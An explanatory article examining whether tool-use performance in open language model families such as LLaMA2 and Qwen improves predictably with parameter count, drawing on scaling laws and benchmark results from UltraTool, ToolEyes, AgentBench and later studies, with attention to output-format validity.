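# Whether tool use improves predictably with model size in open-source language model families

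## Tool calls, model families and what scaling laws predict

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It cannot look up today's weather or change a file on its own, and tool use is the usual way to let it do such things. A developer describes external functions in the model's prompt, and the model can then answer with a tool call, which is a structured output that names a function and supplies its arguments for a program to execute.

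Developers often release one model in several sizes. Meta released LLaMA2 in July 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba released the first Qwen models two months later with 7 and 14 billion. The larger versions cost more to run, and people widely assume that they also use tools better. Testing that assumption requires knowing what a model must do to make a tool call, how small and large models from the same release differ, and what would count as predictable improvement.

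### One tool call from start to finish

Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a documentation page for a software library that runs language models, gives the example of a user asking a chat assistant for the current temperature in Paris. The developer writes two functions, one for temperature and one for wind speed, as ordinary code with a short description attached to each. The library converts the descriptions into JSON, a plain-text format made of labelled fields, and adds them to the prompt with the user's question. The model receives only each function's name, description, and argument names and types, not its code. The temperature function takes a location, written as city and country, and a unit, which must be Celsius or Fahrenheit.

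The model then generates its answer in the usual way, and several things have to go right in one short stretch of text. It has to make a call at all, when it could also apologise for having no live data or make up a number. It has to pick the temperature function over the wind function. And it has to fill in two arguments that the user never fully stated, since the question mentions neither a country nor a unit. In Hugging Face's example the output amounts to this:

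```json
{"name": "get_current_temperature",
 "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

This text has no effect until a program outside the model finds the call in the output, parses it, runs the function and adds the result (here the string "22") to the conversation. The model then runs again on the longer conversation and writes a sentence telling the user that it is 22°C in Paris. Closed models work the same way. According to both OpenAI's *function calling* guide and Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the developer's code runs the functions the developer has defined and sends back the output.

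Other requests depend more on particular steps. In an example from Qwen's *Function Calling*, a guide for the later Qwen3 models, a user says that today is 30 September 2024 and asks for the temperature in San Francisco now and tomorrow. Two similar functions are available, one for the current temperature and one for the temperature on a given date. The right answer is two calls, and the second needs the date 2024-10-01, which is not in the prompt. Qwen's developers also warn that models sometimes produce malformed calls that a program cannot parse. A single missing bracket can make a call fail even when the model chose the right function.

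Since these steps can fail separately, some benchmarks score them separately. *Planning, Creation, Usage* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) introduces UltraTool, a benchmark with separate tests for planning a task, noticing which steps need a tool, selecting the tool and writing its arguments, among others. *ToolEyes* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) averages five scores, including one for the share of a model's outputs that follow the required format, one for tool selection and one for the final answer. An overall tool-use score therefore combines several abilities, and there is no obvious reason for all of them to improve with model size at the same rate.

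### Parameters, families and training data

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count depends mainly on the number of layers and the width of each layer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the approximation 12 × layers × width² for a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of these models. The 7B Qwen model has 32 layers of width 4,096, or 6.4 billion parameters by this formula, and the 14B model has 40 layers of width 5,120, or 12.6 billion. Most of the remaining parameters are in two tables that translate between the vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and the model's internal numbers. These bring the totals to roughly 7.7 and 14.1 billion, so the "7B" in a model's name is approximate.

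Model size is harder to define for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Qwen2-57B-A14B, for example, has 57 billion parameters but uses only 14 billion per token. LLaMA2 and the first Qwen models are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token, so a single parameter count is enough to describe their size.

Parameter count is a poor guide to ability when comparing models from different developers. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for Qwen and LLaMA2 models before any chat training. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Qwen-7B scores 58.2, above both LLaMA2-7B at 46.8 and LLaMA2-13B at 55.0. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gap between the two 7B models is wider, with Qwen at 51.7 and LLaMA2 at 16.7. The developers used different text, tokenizers and training recipes,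 any of which could explain the gaps. A difference more specific to tool use is that Bai and colleagues included about 2,000 examples of tool use and similar agent tasks in the fine-tuning that turned the raw Qwen models into chat assistants. If Qwen-7B makes better tool calls than LLaMA2-13B, that is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size.

Comparing sizes within a model family removes much of this. A model family here means models released together in several sizes with closely similar architecture, data and training method. A size curve plots benchmark score against parameter count within one family. The more the developer changed besides size, the less clearly the curve shows the effect of size. The first difference to check is the amount of training text.

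| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2.0 trillion | 286 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2.0 trillion | 154 |
| LLaMA2-34B (not released with the others) | 2.0 trillion | 59 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 2.0 trillion | 29 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 2.2 trillion | 1,222 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.4 trillion | 343 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.0 trillion | 214 |

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained every size on 2 trillion tokens from the same mix, with the same context length and batch size. The models from 34B up had half the peak learning rate of the smaller ones and used grouped-query attention, which makes large models more efficient to run. Neither difference looks like a major confound, though the released models alone are not enough to rule them out. Training compute also grew with size, because larger models need more computation per token. The 7B model took 184,320 GPU-hours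 and the 70B model took 1,720,320. A LLaMA2 size curve therefore shows the joint effect of more parameters and more compute on a fixed amount of text.

In the first Qwen family, the 14B model trained on 25% more tokens than the 7B model, so the extra text may account for part of any difference between them. Alibaba later added a 72B model, which the technical report does not cover. Later Qwen families are closer to LLaMA2, with more uniform training data across sizes. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), all the dense models except the smallest, at 0.5B, trained on the same dataset of over 7 trillion tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives over 30 trillion tokens for every size in the first stage of training.

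### What the scaling laws predict

The belief that larger models are predictably better comes from credible research on loss. While a model trains, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% on the correct token.

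Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along smooth power laws. For models with plenty of data, their formula is:

$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that loss follows L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding the vocabulary tables) and N_c is a constant fitted to the data, about 8.8 × 10¹³. Each doubling of N therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. The paper reports similar laws for the amount of data and for training compute, and diminishing returns when either parameters or data stay fixed while the other grows. Meta increased the parameters at fixed data with LLaMA2.

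Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put parameters and data into one formula, which they fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs:

$L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b$

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, so this is well above zero.
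- A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters. A sets how large it is and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^b is the matching penalty for having trained on a finite amount of text.

The formula is still widely used, but its original constants have been corrected. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the reported fit described them badly. One cause was rounding, and the other was a fitting procedure that stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of estimating scaling laws, uses the formula as its main case.

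With D set to 2 trillion tokens, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.065 for LLaMA2 7B, 2.030 for 13B and 1.965 for 70B. The parameter penalty falls from 0.182 for 7B to 0.081 for 70B, while the data penalty stays at 0.066. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of size, because LLaMA2's real losses depend on its own text and tokenizer, and both the 70B size and the 2 trillion tokens lie outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the predicted loss by about 5%, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 12.7% to 14.0%. The uncorrected constants, before rounding, give lower losses but almost the same differences between sizes. For Qwen, only about a ninth of the predicted improvement from 7B to 14B comes from the extra data, and the rest comes from the larger model size.

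The two groups disagreed about how to divide extra training compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both by about 3.2 times. They attribute the disagreement partly to a learning-rate schedule in the earlier work that made short training runs look worse than they needed to. Their rule works out to roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. To test it, they trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with the same compute as the older Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

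Every model in the table above was trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter, and most were trained on far more. The 20-token rule minimises training loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately overtrain small models to make them cheap to use.

These laws all predict loss. None includes a term for benchmark scores or for the share of tool calls that a program can execute. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would continue to translate into better performance on language tasks. The Chinchilla results suggest that it mostly does. Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test text, and it scored higher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. It scored lower on four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

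There are further reasons to be cautious about applying scaling laws to tool calls. Loss is an average over ordinary text, so one slightly worse guess barely changes it, while a single wrong token can make a tool call fail. These formulas also use loss measured before fine-tuning, but a chat model gets most of its training on tool formats during fine-tuning. A separate literature examines whether a second formula can predict scores from loss, including for so-called emergent abilities, which seem to appear abruptly at some size.

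### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who call the effect of model size on tool use predictable may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

**Direction.** The least demanding claim is that larger models in a family score higher. People take this claim for granted most often, but it still needs testing. When Ye and colleagues tested the LLaMA2 chat models on ToolEyes, the 70B model scored lower than the 7B model.

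**Extrapolation** means calculating a large model's score from the scores of smaller ones, within a stated error. In a made-up family that scores 20 at 7B and 25 at 13B, a straight line on a logarithmic size axis puts the 70B model at about 39. If that model really scores 60, the forecast got the direction right but was too far off to be useful. A score that falls steadily with size (inverse scaling) contradicts the claim that scores rise with size, but is still easy to extrapolate.

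Extrapolation is also hard to test on released models. LLaMA2 has three public sizes, so a line drawn through two of them can be checked against only one more. Hoffmann and colleagues had over 400 runs for their scaling law for loss, yet even with 240 of those points, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated its constant B at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. A curve through three benchmark scores deserves much less trust than that scaling law.

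**Ranking** means predicting which of several models will do best, without necessarily predicting how well. Within one family, ranking models by size makes the same claim as predicting direction. Across families, parameter count can give the wrong order. It would have put LLaMA2-13B ahead of Qwen-7B on MMLU, but Qwen-7B scored higher. Another predictor, such as scores on benchmarks that don't involve tools, might do better. A ranking can also hold when extrapolation fails. For example, a harder set of tasks might halve every model's score without changing the order. A developer choosing between existing models may need only the order, but one deciding whether to pay for training a 70B model needs an estimate of its score.

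## Overall scores at 7B, 13B and 70B in LLaMA2 and Qwen

In January 2024, Huang and colleagues tested 14 models on UltraTool, including three sizes of LLaMA2 and three of Qwen. They concluded that tool use improves with model size, and their scores support this in every family they tested at more than one size. However, the scores are much less useful for predicting how well a larger model will do.

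### What UltraTool measures

Experts in 22 domains, such as alarms, flights and hotels, wrote requests, most of which need several tool calls. GPT-4 then produced variations and harder versions. In one harder version, the user wants a French tour guide who is free in early September and rated at least 4.5 stars, and then a visit to the Louvre on 1 September. GPT-4 also drafted a step-by-step solution to each request, and human experts corrected these drafts. The benchmark has 5,824 examples, averaging about 12 steps and 2.7 tool calls each. The originals are in Chinese, with a full English translation.

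The benchmark's 2,032 tools are descriptions without working code, so Huang and colleagues compare a model's calls with a reference answer instead of running them. A call that would have worked can lose marks for differing from the reference, and models never have to handle errors returned by a tool.

The test set has 1,000 examples for each of six abilities:

- planning the task
- noticing that the available tools don't cover a step
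- describing the missing tool
- recognising which steps need a tool
- choosing the tool
- filling in its arguments

After the planning test, the models receive a correct plan, so a bad plan doesn't lower their other scores. GPT-4 grades the two most open-ended tests, planning and describing a missing tool, on a scale of 1 to 10. Its grades correlated strongly with those of human experts on a sample of 140 answers. GPT-4 is also one of the models tested, so its top overall score of 74.58 in English is somewhat suspect. This possible bias matters less when comparing two sizes of LLaMA2.

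### Every family improves with size

The table gives overall scores out of 100. Vicuna is a family of chat models made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA models on conversations with ChatGPT. Baichuan2 comes from the Chinese company Baichuan.

| Family | Language | 7B | 13B or 14B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | English | 8.93 | 35.07 | 51.90 |
| LLaMA2 | Chinese | 8.29 | 26.40 | 49.17 |
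| Qwen | English | 30.33 | 36.20 | 62.94 |
| Qwen | Chinese | 31.65 | 36.96 | 64.12 |
| Vicuna | English | 30.19 | 45.23 | – |
| Vicuna | Chinese | 27.05 | 42.42 | – |
| Baichuan2 | English | 28.55 | 42.08 | – |
| Baichuan2 | Chinese | 24.31 | 46.86 | – |

The larger model scores higher in all 12 comparisons between neighbouring sizes. The comparisons are not all independent, because the two languages cover the same tasks. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the smallest gain in the table is 5.3 points, while the standard error of a right-or-wrong score with 1,000 examples is at most 1.6 points.

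The size of the gain varies a lot between families. In English, going from 7B to 13B adds 26 points for LLaMA2, 15 for Vicuna and 14 for Baichuan2, while going from 7B to 14B adds only 6 for Qwen. LLaMA2 and Qwen also have scores for a third, larger model, and their trends differ. LLaMA2 gains about 29 points per doubling of size between 7B and 13B, but only 7 per doubling from 13B to 70B. Qwen gains 6 points per doubling between 7B and 14B, and 11 per doubling above 14B. Qwen's 14B model was trained on more text than its 7B model, which may account for some of the gain between them.

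### Predicting the largest model from the two smaller ones

Suppose that a developer had tested only the two smaller models in each family and wanted to forecast the third. The simplest method is to draw a straight line through the two scores, with size on a logarithmic axis:

$S_3 = S_2 + (S_2 - S_1) × ln(N_3/N_2) / ln(N_2/N_1)$

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the scores from the smallest model to the largest, and N₁, N₂ and N₃ are their parameter counts. For LLaMA2 in English, the 13B model scores 35.07, which is 26.14 points higher than the 7B model. The step from 13B to 70B is 2.72 times as long on the logarithmic axis as the step from 7B to 13B, so the forecast for 70B is 35.07 + 26.14 × 2.72, or about 106, which is above the maximum score of 100.

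An impossible forecast is a reason to try another scale. A common choice is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction of 1. A straight line on this scale flattens as it approaches 0 or 100 and can never cross either. It still misses badly:

| Model | Actual score | Forecast, straight line | Forecast, logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B, English | 52 | 106 | 98 |
| LLaMA2-70B, Chinese | 49 | 76 | 94 |
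| Qwen-72B, English | 63 | 50 | 51 |
| Qwen-72B, Chinese | 64 | 50 | 51 |

Both methods forecast far too high a score for LLaMA2-70B and too low a score for Qwen-72B. For LLaMA2 in Chinese, using the logit scale makes the forecast worse. Still, all eight forecasts correctly predict that the larger model scores higher.

A more complex formula would also be unlikely to forecast these scores well. LLaMA2-13B and Qwen-14B are only about a point apart in English, but the largest models in the two families are 11 points apart. A rule based only on the middle model's size and score would give similar forecasts for both families, so it would miss at least one by around 5 points. Adding the smallest model doesn't obviously help. LLaMA2's score rose faster from the smallest model to the middle one, but its largest model scored lower than Qwen's. A rule that assumes fast early growth will continue would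 therefore raise LLaMA2's forecast relative to Qwen's, when it should be lower.

### What three sizes can establish

Three scores are enough to show whether performance rose at each step, and enough to reject a particular line through the first two. They say very little about which curve is right. The scaling-law form that *Ambiguous Fits* examines has 2k + 1 adjustable numbers for k inputs. With parameter count as the only input, that makes three: a limit, a multiplier and an exponent. Adapted to scores that rise towards a limit, the curve is:

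$S = C - A/N^a$

This passes exactly through all three English LLaMA2 scores if the limit C is about 53.6. Taken literally, the curve implies that no LLaMA2 model of any size could score above 54 on a test where Qwen-72B scored 63. But a curve with three adjustable numbers can match almost any three scores that level off, so the perfect fit is not evidence of such a limit. The curve can't match Qwen's scores, because Qwen's gain per doubling increases.

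More models per family would help, but training them is expensive. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) suggests two cheaper options. Using checkpoints saved partway through training greatly improved the fits in that study. Taking a scaling law fitted to another family and adjusting it with a single model from the family of interest sometimes gave accurate estimates.

Using one family's gain per doubling to forecast the other's score doesn't work well on UltraTool's English scores. Applying LLaMA2's gain above 13B to Qwen-14B gives a forecast of 53 for Qwen-72B, 10 points too low. Applying Qwen's gain above 14B to LLaMA2-13B gives 63 for LLaMA2-70B, 11 points too high. These errors are smaller than most in the table above, but about as large as the gap between the two families that a forecast would need to capture.

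### How averaging shapes the curve

UltraTool's overall score is a plain average of nine columns that measure quite different things. Scores in the planning column vary little, with all 14 models between 60 and 74 in English. Planning is also the only test that doesn't require JSON output. It contributes 7.3 points to LLaMA2-7B's overall score of 8.93. The model averages 1.9 on the other eight columns, partly because many of its answers are not valid JSON.

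Much of the gain from 7B to 13B comes from no longer failing almost completely on the structured tests. That gain cannot be repeated at larger sizes, which helps explain the forecast of 106.

The forecast error also depends on how the average weights the six abilities. Three of them count twice, once scored step by step and once scored on the whole example. Counting each ability once would change Qwen's three English scores to 32.3, 39.2 and 63.4. The straight-line forecast for Qwen-72B would then be 55.6, and its error would fall from 13 points to 8.

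The way scores are averaged can even change whether a larger model scores higher than a smaller one. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested models in eight interactive settings, including a computer terminal, databases, a card game and online shopping. Typical scores ranged from 3.5 in a puzzle game to 30.7 in the shopping task, so a plain average would have given shopping far more influence. Liu and colleagues therefore divided each score by the average for that task across all models before combining them. On this measure, the LLaMA2 chat models scored 0.34 at 7B, 0.77 at 13B and 0.78 at 70B. Their plain averages are 5.0, 11.3 and 9.8, which put the 70B model below the 13B model.

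The 13B and 70B models also differed widely in individual settings, despite their near-tie overall. The 70B model did better in four settings, including the terminal and web browsing. It did worse in three, with a particularly large drop in shopping, from 25.3 to 5.6. Both models scored zero on the puzzles.

Liu and colleagues re-ran the tests, got the same result and suggested that Meta had trained the 70B model on too little text. That explanation is doubtful, because Meta trained the model on more text per parameter than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Too little text might explain a small gain over the 13B model but not, by itself, the drop in the shopping score.

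### When the family matters more than the size

In UltraTool, Mistral-7B scored 54.76 in English and 55.05 in Chinese, beating LLaMA2-70B in both languages with a tenth of the parameters. Among the open models, only Qwen-72B scored higher. The six models of about 7B ranged from 8.93 to 54.76 in English, a spread of 46 points, which is slightly more than the gain from LLaMA2-7B to LLaMA2-70B.

Huang and colleagues tested only one size of Mistral, so its score doesn't conflict with their claim about scale. The scores alone can't show which part of Mistral's training or design made the difference.

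Model family can matter more than size in newer models too. *ToolFailBench* (2026) reports that, on its measure of clean tool use, Llama-3.1 improves from 47.3% at 8B to 62.6% at 70B, and Qwen2.5 improves from 65.3% at 7B to 79.0% at 72B. The 7B Qwen model therefore scores higher than the 70B Llama model. The gap is far wider on tasks where the right decision is to call no tool.

A small model's advantage may also disappear after further training. In *GenTool*, He, Neville and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on tool selection, using a test they built from UltraTool's single-tool requests. Before fine-tuning, a later version of Mistral-7B was the most accurate, at 45.3%. After they fine-tuned all four models on their own data, it came last at 80.3%, behind a 1B Llama model at 86.3%.

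### What later tests found

The first serious challenge to UltraTool's claim came in the same month, from Ye and colleagues' ToolEyes. LLaMA2 chat models scored 13.59 overall on ToolEyes at 7B, 17.98 at 13B and 5.29 at 70B. Vicuna-1.5's score fell from 38.76 at 7B to 24.27 at 13B, whereas Vicuna's score on UltraTool rose by half.

Ye and colleagues traced the drops to tendencies that interfered with the required format. LLaMA2-70B tended to add conversational sentences after its tool choice, and it failed completely on 91% of the test. The larger Vicuna model more often inserted stray characters that made tool names wrong. Ye and colleagues concluded that the larger models' core abilities had improved, but that these tendencies had also become stronger. Huang and colleagues cleaned up model outputs before scoring them, which may be one reason they found the opposite trend.

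Benchmark errors can also distort how scores appear to change with model size. *ToLeaP* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 tool-use benchmarks and found that T-Eval's prompt template for LLaMA2 had the wrong marker for the end of the user's turn. Another benchmark cut answers off at a length that many models exceeded. The paper estimated that at least 10% of the failures it reviewed came from mistakes in the benchmarks. Such faults may not affect every size equally, so small differences in early LLaMA2 results deserve little weight.

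Newer Qwen families mostly support the claim about direction:

- *Enhancing LLM Tool Use with High-quality Instruction Data from Knowledge Graph* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 scores on T-Eval keep rising from 0.5B to 14B.
- *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) also finds that larger Qwen2.5 models are more accurate, though some small models specialised for tool use match large general ones.
- *GenesisFunc* (2026) finds steady gains for Qwen3 from 4B to 32B on BFCL, a widely used test of function calling.
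- *RecoAtlas* (2026) finds the same for Qwen3.5 on a task where models use tools to recommend products. Models only start to beat a simple program without a language model at around 4B.

*I-PTC* (2026) provides the most informative of the newer results. It tests eight sizes of Qwen3.5 on 240 tasks with simulated services and averages the results over three runs. A program scores the final answer or the final state of the service, so models get credit for a correct result however they reach it. The models attempted the tasks with ordinary tool calls and, separately, by writing a program that makes the calls.

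| Qwen3.5 model | Active parameters | Ordinary tool calls (%) | Calls from a program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.8B | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 2B | 2B | 10.3 | 8.9 |
| 4B | 4B | 26.9 | 32.2 |
| 9B | 9B | 32.1 | 43.5 |
| 27B | 27B | 62.6 | 79.4 |
| 35B-A3B | 3B | 36.7 | 66.2 |
| 122B-A10B | 10B | 59.6 | 72.2 |
| 397B-A17B | 17B | 43.5 | 75.3 |

The first five models are dense and allow a better test of extrapolation than LLaMA2 does. A straight line fitted to the four smallest on the logit scale forecasts the 27B model's scores well, giving 61% with ordinary calls (actual 62.6%) and 77% with calls from a program (actual 79.4%). The same method with only the 4B and 9B models gives 40% and 60%, so much of the failure with LLaMA2 and Qwen may come from having just two models to extrapolate from. However, the step from 9B to 27B is only threefold, compared with more than fivefold from LLaMA2-13B to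 70B. The choice of scale also matters, since a straight line fitted to the raw percentages for the same four models is about 17 points too low in both cases.

The other three are mixture-of-experts models, and their scores with ordinary tool calls don't follow size. The largest, with 397 billion parameters, scores 16 points below the 122B model. Run-to-run variation is under one point for both, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Active parameters don't explain it either, because the 397B model has more of those too. When the models write programs to call the tools instead, their scores rise with size, from 66.2% to 72.2% to 75.3%.

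## Producing output that a program can read

A program called a parser extracts the function's name and arguments from a model's text. If it can't read a call, the model usually scores zero, even if it chose the right tool. Some of the apparent improvement in tool use in larger models is therefore better formatting, and UltraTool's figures for LLaMA2 and Qwen allow a rough estimate of how much.

### How a parser reads a tool call

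A JSON parser reads from the opening bracket to the matching closing one. One missing bracket or quotation mark makes the whole text invalid, and so does anything other than blank space after the last bracket. The parser then reports an error and normally returns nothing, not even the parts that were correct.

Some benchmarks instead use ReAct, a format in which the model writes its reasoning after "Thought:", the function name after "Action:", and the arguments, as JSON, after "Action Input:", each on its own line. The parser splits the text at these labels, so a missing label breaks parsing just as a missing bracket does.

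In one ToolEyes example from Ye and colleagues, the 70B LLaMA2 chat model had to compare how often Canadians search for coffee and milk. It picked the Google Trends function, wrote nine arguments and closed the bracket, but a program could not read the call because the model added "Please provide your answer in the format above." on the same line. UltraTool's examples include answers from Vicuna-7B that stop halfway through a step and leave every bracket open. Another model, ChatGLM3-6B, had to list which steps of a plan need a tool, but it described an algorithm for making the list instead.

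A more lenient parser could have accepted the coffee call by keeping the first complete JSON object and ignoring the rest. Developers can also use constrained decoding, which stops the model from generating any token that would break the format. The valid-output rate (the share of answers that a program can parse) therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model.

Whether a model produces output that a program can read also depends on the prompt. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) tested three open models of 7B to 9B parameters and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. All four solved between 77% and 85% of the problems, but none produced any valid JSON answers when the prompt gave no formatting guidance.

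Training can also teach a model the wrong format. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) scores format separately from the choice of tool. Two 8B models built for tool calls scored low on format because they wrote only the call, while the benchmark also required written reasoning steps. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the format only 71% of the time, which the paper attributes to overlong reasoning.

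### Valid-output rates in UltraTool

The table gives the percentage of English answers that were valid in the five UltraTool tests that require JSON. Huang and colleagues included one worked example in each prompt and cleaned up the answers before checking them.

| Model | Noticing a missing tool | Describing the missing tool | Recognising steps that need a tool | Choosing the tool | Filling in arguments | Average |
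|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 3.6 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 19.12 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 97.1 | 89.8 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 93.24 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 99.0 | 93.5 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 97.00 |
| Qwen-7B | 97.7 | 91.8 | 99.7 | 97.4 | 96.1 | 96.54 |
| Qwen-14B | 89.9 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 67.0 | 94.9 | 89.20 |
| Qwen-72B | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.68 |

LLaMA2 makes almost all of its improvement between 7B and 13B and has little left to gain after that. Qwen starts near the top, falls at 14B and then recovers. Huang and colleagues write that the rate rises with model scale. That holds for LLaMA2, Vicuna and Baichuan2 in both languages, but Qwen-14B is an exception in English, mainly because a third of its tool-selection answers were invalid.

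Huang and colleagues also report that models with higher valid-output rates tend to have higher overall scores, but much of that pattern comes from LLaMA2-7B. The other 13 models all have valid-output rates in English between 88% and 100%, yet their overall scores range from 28 to 75. Above about 90%, then, the rate is a poor predictor of how well a model uses tools. For example, Qwen-7B and LLaMA2-70B have nearly the same rate, but LLaMA2-70B scores 22 points higher.

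### Separating formatting from choosing the tool

For tool selection, UltraTool gives both a valid-output rate and a score for the share of individual steps where the model named the right tool. Dividing one by the other estimates how accurate the model was when a program could read its answer:

$c = s/v$

Here s is the score, v is the valid-output rate as a fraction, and c is the estimated accuracy on valid answers. For LLaMA2-7B, c is 2.06 / 0.311, or 6.6.

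| Model | Tool-selection score | Valid answers (%) | Estimated accuracy on valid answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2.06 | 31.1 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 26.39 | 91.5 | 28.8 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 53.66 | 94.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 14.95 | 97.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen-14B | 19.55 | 67.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen-72B | 84.31 | 100.0 | 84.3 |

For LLaMA2, the correction adds less than 5 points at any size. The 7B model rarely chose the right tool even when its JSON was valid, so bad formatting only partly explains its near-zero score. Between 7B and 13B, the share of valid outputs tripled and accuracy on those outputs more than quadrupled. From 13B to 70B, nearly all the gain came from better tool choices.

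The correction matters much more for Qwen. Its raw score rises by less than 5 points from 7B to 14B, which looks like a stall, but its accuracy among valid answers rises from about 15% to 29%, level with LLaMA2-13B. The correction also changes the result on the test of whether models notice that a tool is missing. Qwen's raw score drops from 24.70 at 7B to 22.76 at 14B, but dividing by the valid-output rates gives 25.3 for both.

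The division assumes that every invalid answer scored zero and that invalid answers covered about as many steps as valid ones. Treating the result as the model's score with perfect formatting requires the stronger assumption that the requests that produced invalid answers were no harder than the rest. They may well have been harder, since a longer plan leaves more room for a mistake in the JSON, in which case the corrected figures are too high.

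Dropping the stronger assumption gives a range for each score. Qwen-14B's score would stay at 19.6 if all its unreadable answers were wrong and rise to about 52.6 if they were all right. Qwen-7B's range is 15.0 to 17.6. The 14B model is ahead either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Formatting explains much less of Qwen's small overall gain from 7B to 14B. If the 14B model had matched the 7B model's valid-output rate on tool selection, its overall score would have been only about 38.0 instead of 36.2.

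The Chinese results can't confirm any of this, because the rows for Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B in Huang and colleagues' table of valid-output rates are identical to the last digit in all five tests. This is very probably a copying error, and the table doesn't show which model the numbers belong to. The missing figures would have helped show whether the fall in Qwen's Chinese tool-selection score, from 21.96 at 7B to 19.73 at 14B, is another formatting failure or a real decline.

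### Larger models that formatted worse

In UltraTool, formatting mostly improves with size, but ToolEyes found the reverse in two families. Its 382 requests cover seven areas, including text generation, real-time search and finance, and were written by people who work in them. The 568 real tools return real results. A model has up to nine turns to call tools and answer the user, and it must use the ReAct format. The open models saw five worked examples first.

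The five ToolEyes scores work as follows:

- **Format alignment** is the share of turns that the parser can read.
- **Intent comprehension** measures whether the model's reasoning stays on what the user wants, including anything the user adds later.
- **Behaviour planning** multiplies a grade for how useful the reasoning is by a grade for how logical it is.
- **Tool selection** covers only readable turns. It combines a check that the tool and arguments exist in the documentation with a grade for how well the tool fits the model's stated reasoning.
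- **Answer organisation** is the quality of the final answer, or zero if the model doesn't answer within nine turns.

Fixed rules determine the grades for format, the documentation check and the turn limit, and GPT-4 grades the rest. When comparing pairs of attempts, GPT-4 agreed with human judges at least 83.5% of the time.

Format alignment is only a fifth of the total score, but bad formatting can ruin the other scores too. If the parser can't read a call, the model gets no tool result to base its answer on.

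The largest LLaMA2 and Vicuna-1.5 models scored below their 7B versions in all seven areas, so a few odd requests are unlikely to explain their lower overall scores. When Ye and colleagues presented the work at the COLING conference in January 2025, they still concluded that larger size made tool use worse.

For LLaMA2, they blame chat training, which would explain polite additions like the one in the coffee example. Turns with such sentences became more common as the models got larger. The 7B model's answers instead often drifted from the user's question, and it needed 7.0 turns on average, against 2.8 for GPT-4.

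Dividing the overall score by the success rate is not much help here. LLaMA2-70B failed completely on 91% of the test and scored 5.29 overall. If the failures all scored zero, it averaged about 59 on the remaining requests, but there were only about 34 of these, and they may have been the easy ones.

Vicuna's problem was that it added backslashes to tool names. It would write `get\_threads\_with\_preview` instead of `get_threads_with_preview`, so the names no longer matched. Such backslashes are common in Markdown, a text-formatting syntax in which a bare underscore can start italics. Vicuna's training conversations may have contained many of them, though Ye and colleagues don't trace the source.

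Their figures separate this spelling problem from the choice of tool. From 7B to 13B, the share of Vicuna's calls that matched the documentation fell from 63.5% to 51.9%, while the grade for how well the tool fitted the model's reasoning rose from 89.3 to 93.1. The larger model was slightly better at picking the tool it had argued for but worse at writing the tool's name. Deleting the backslashes before checking the names would probably have recovered many of the mismatched calls.

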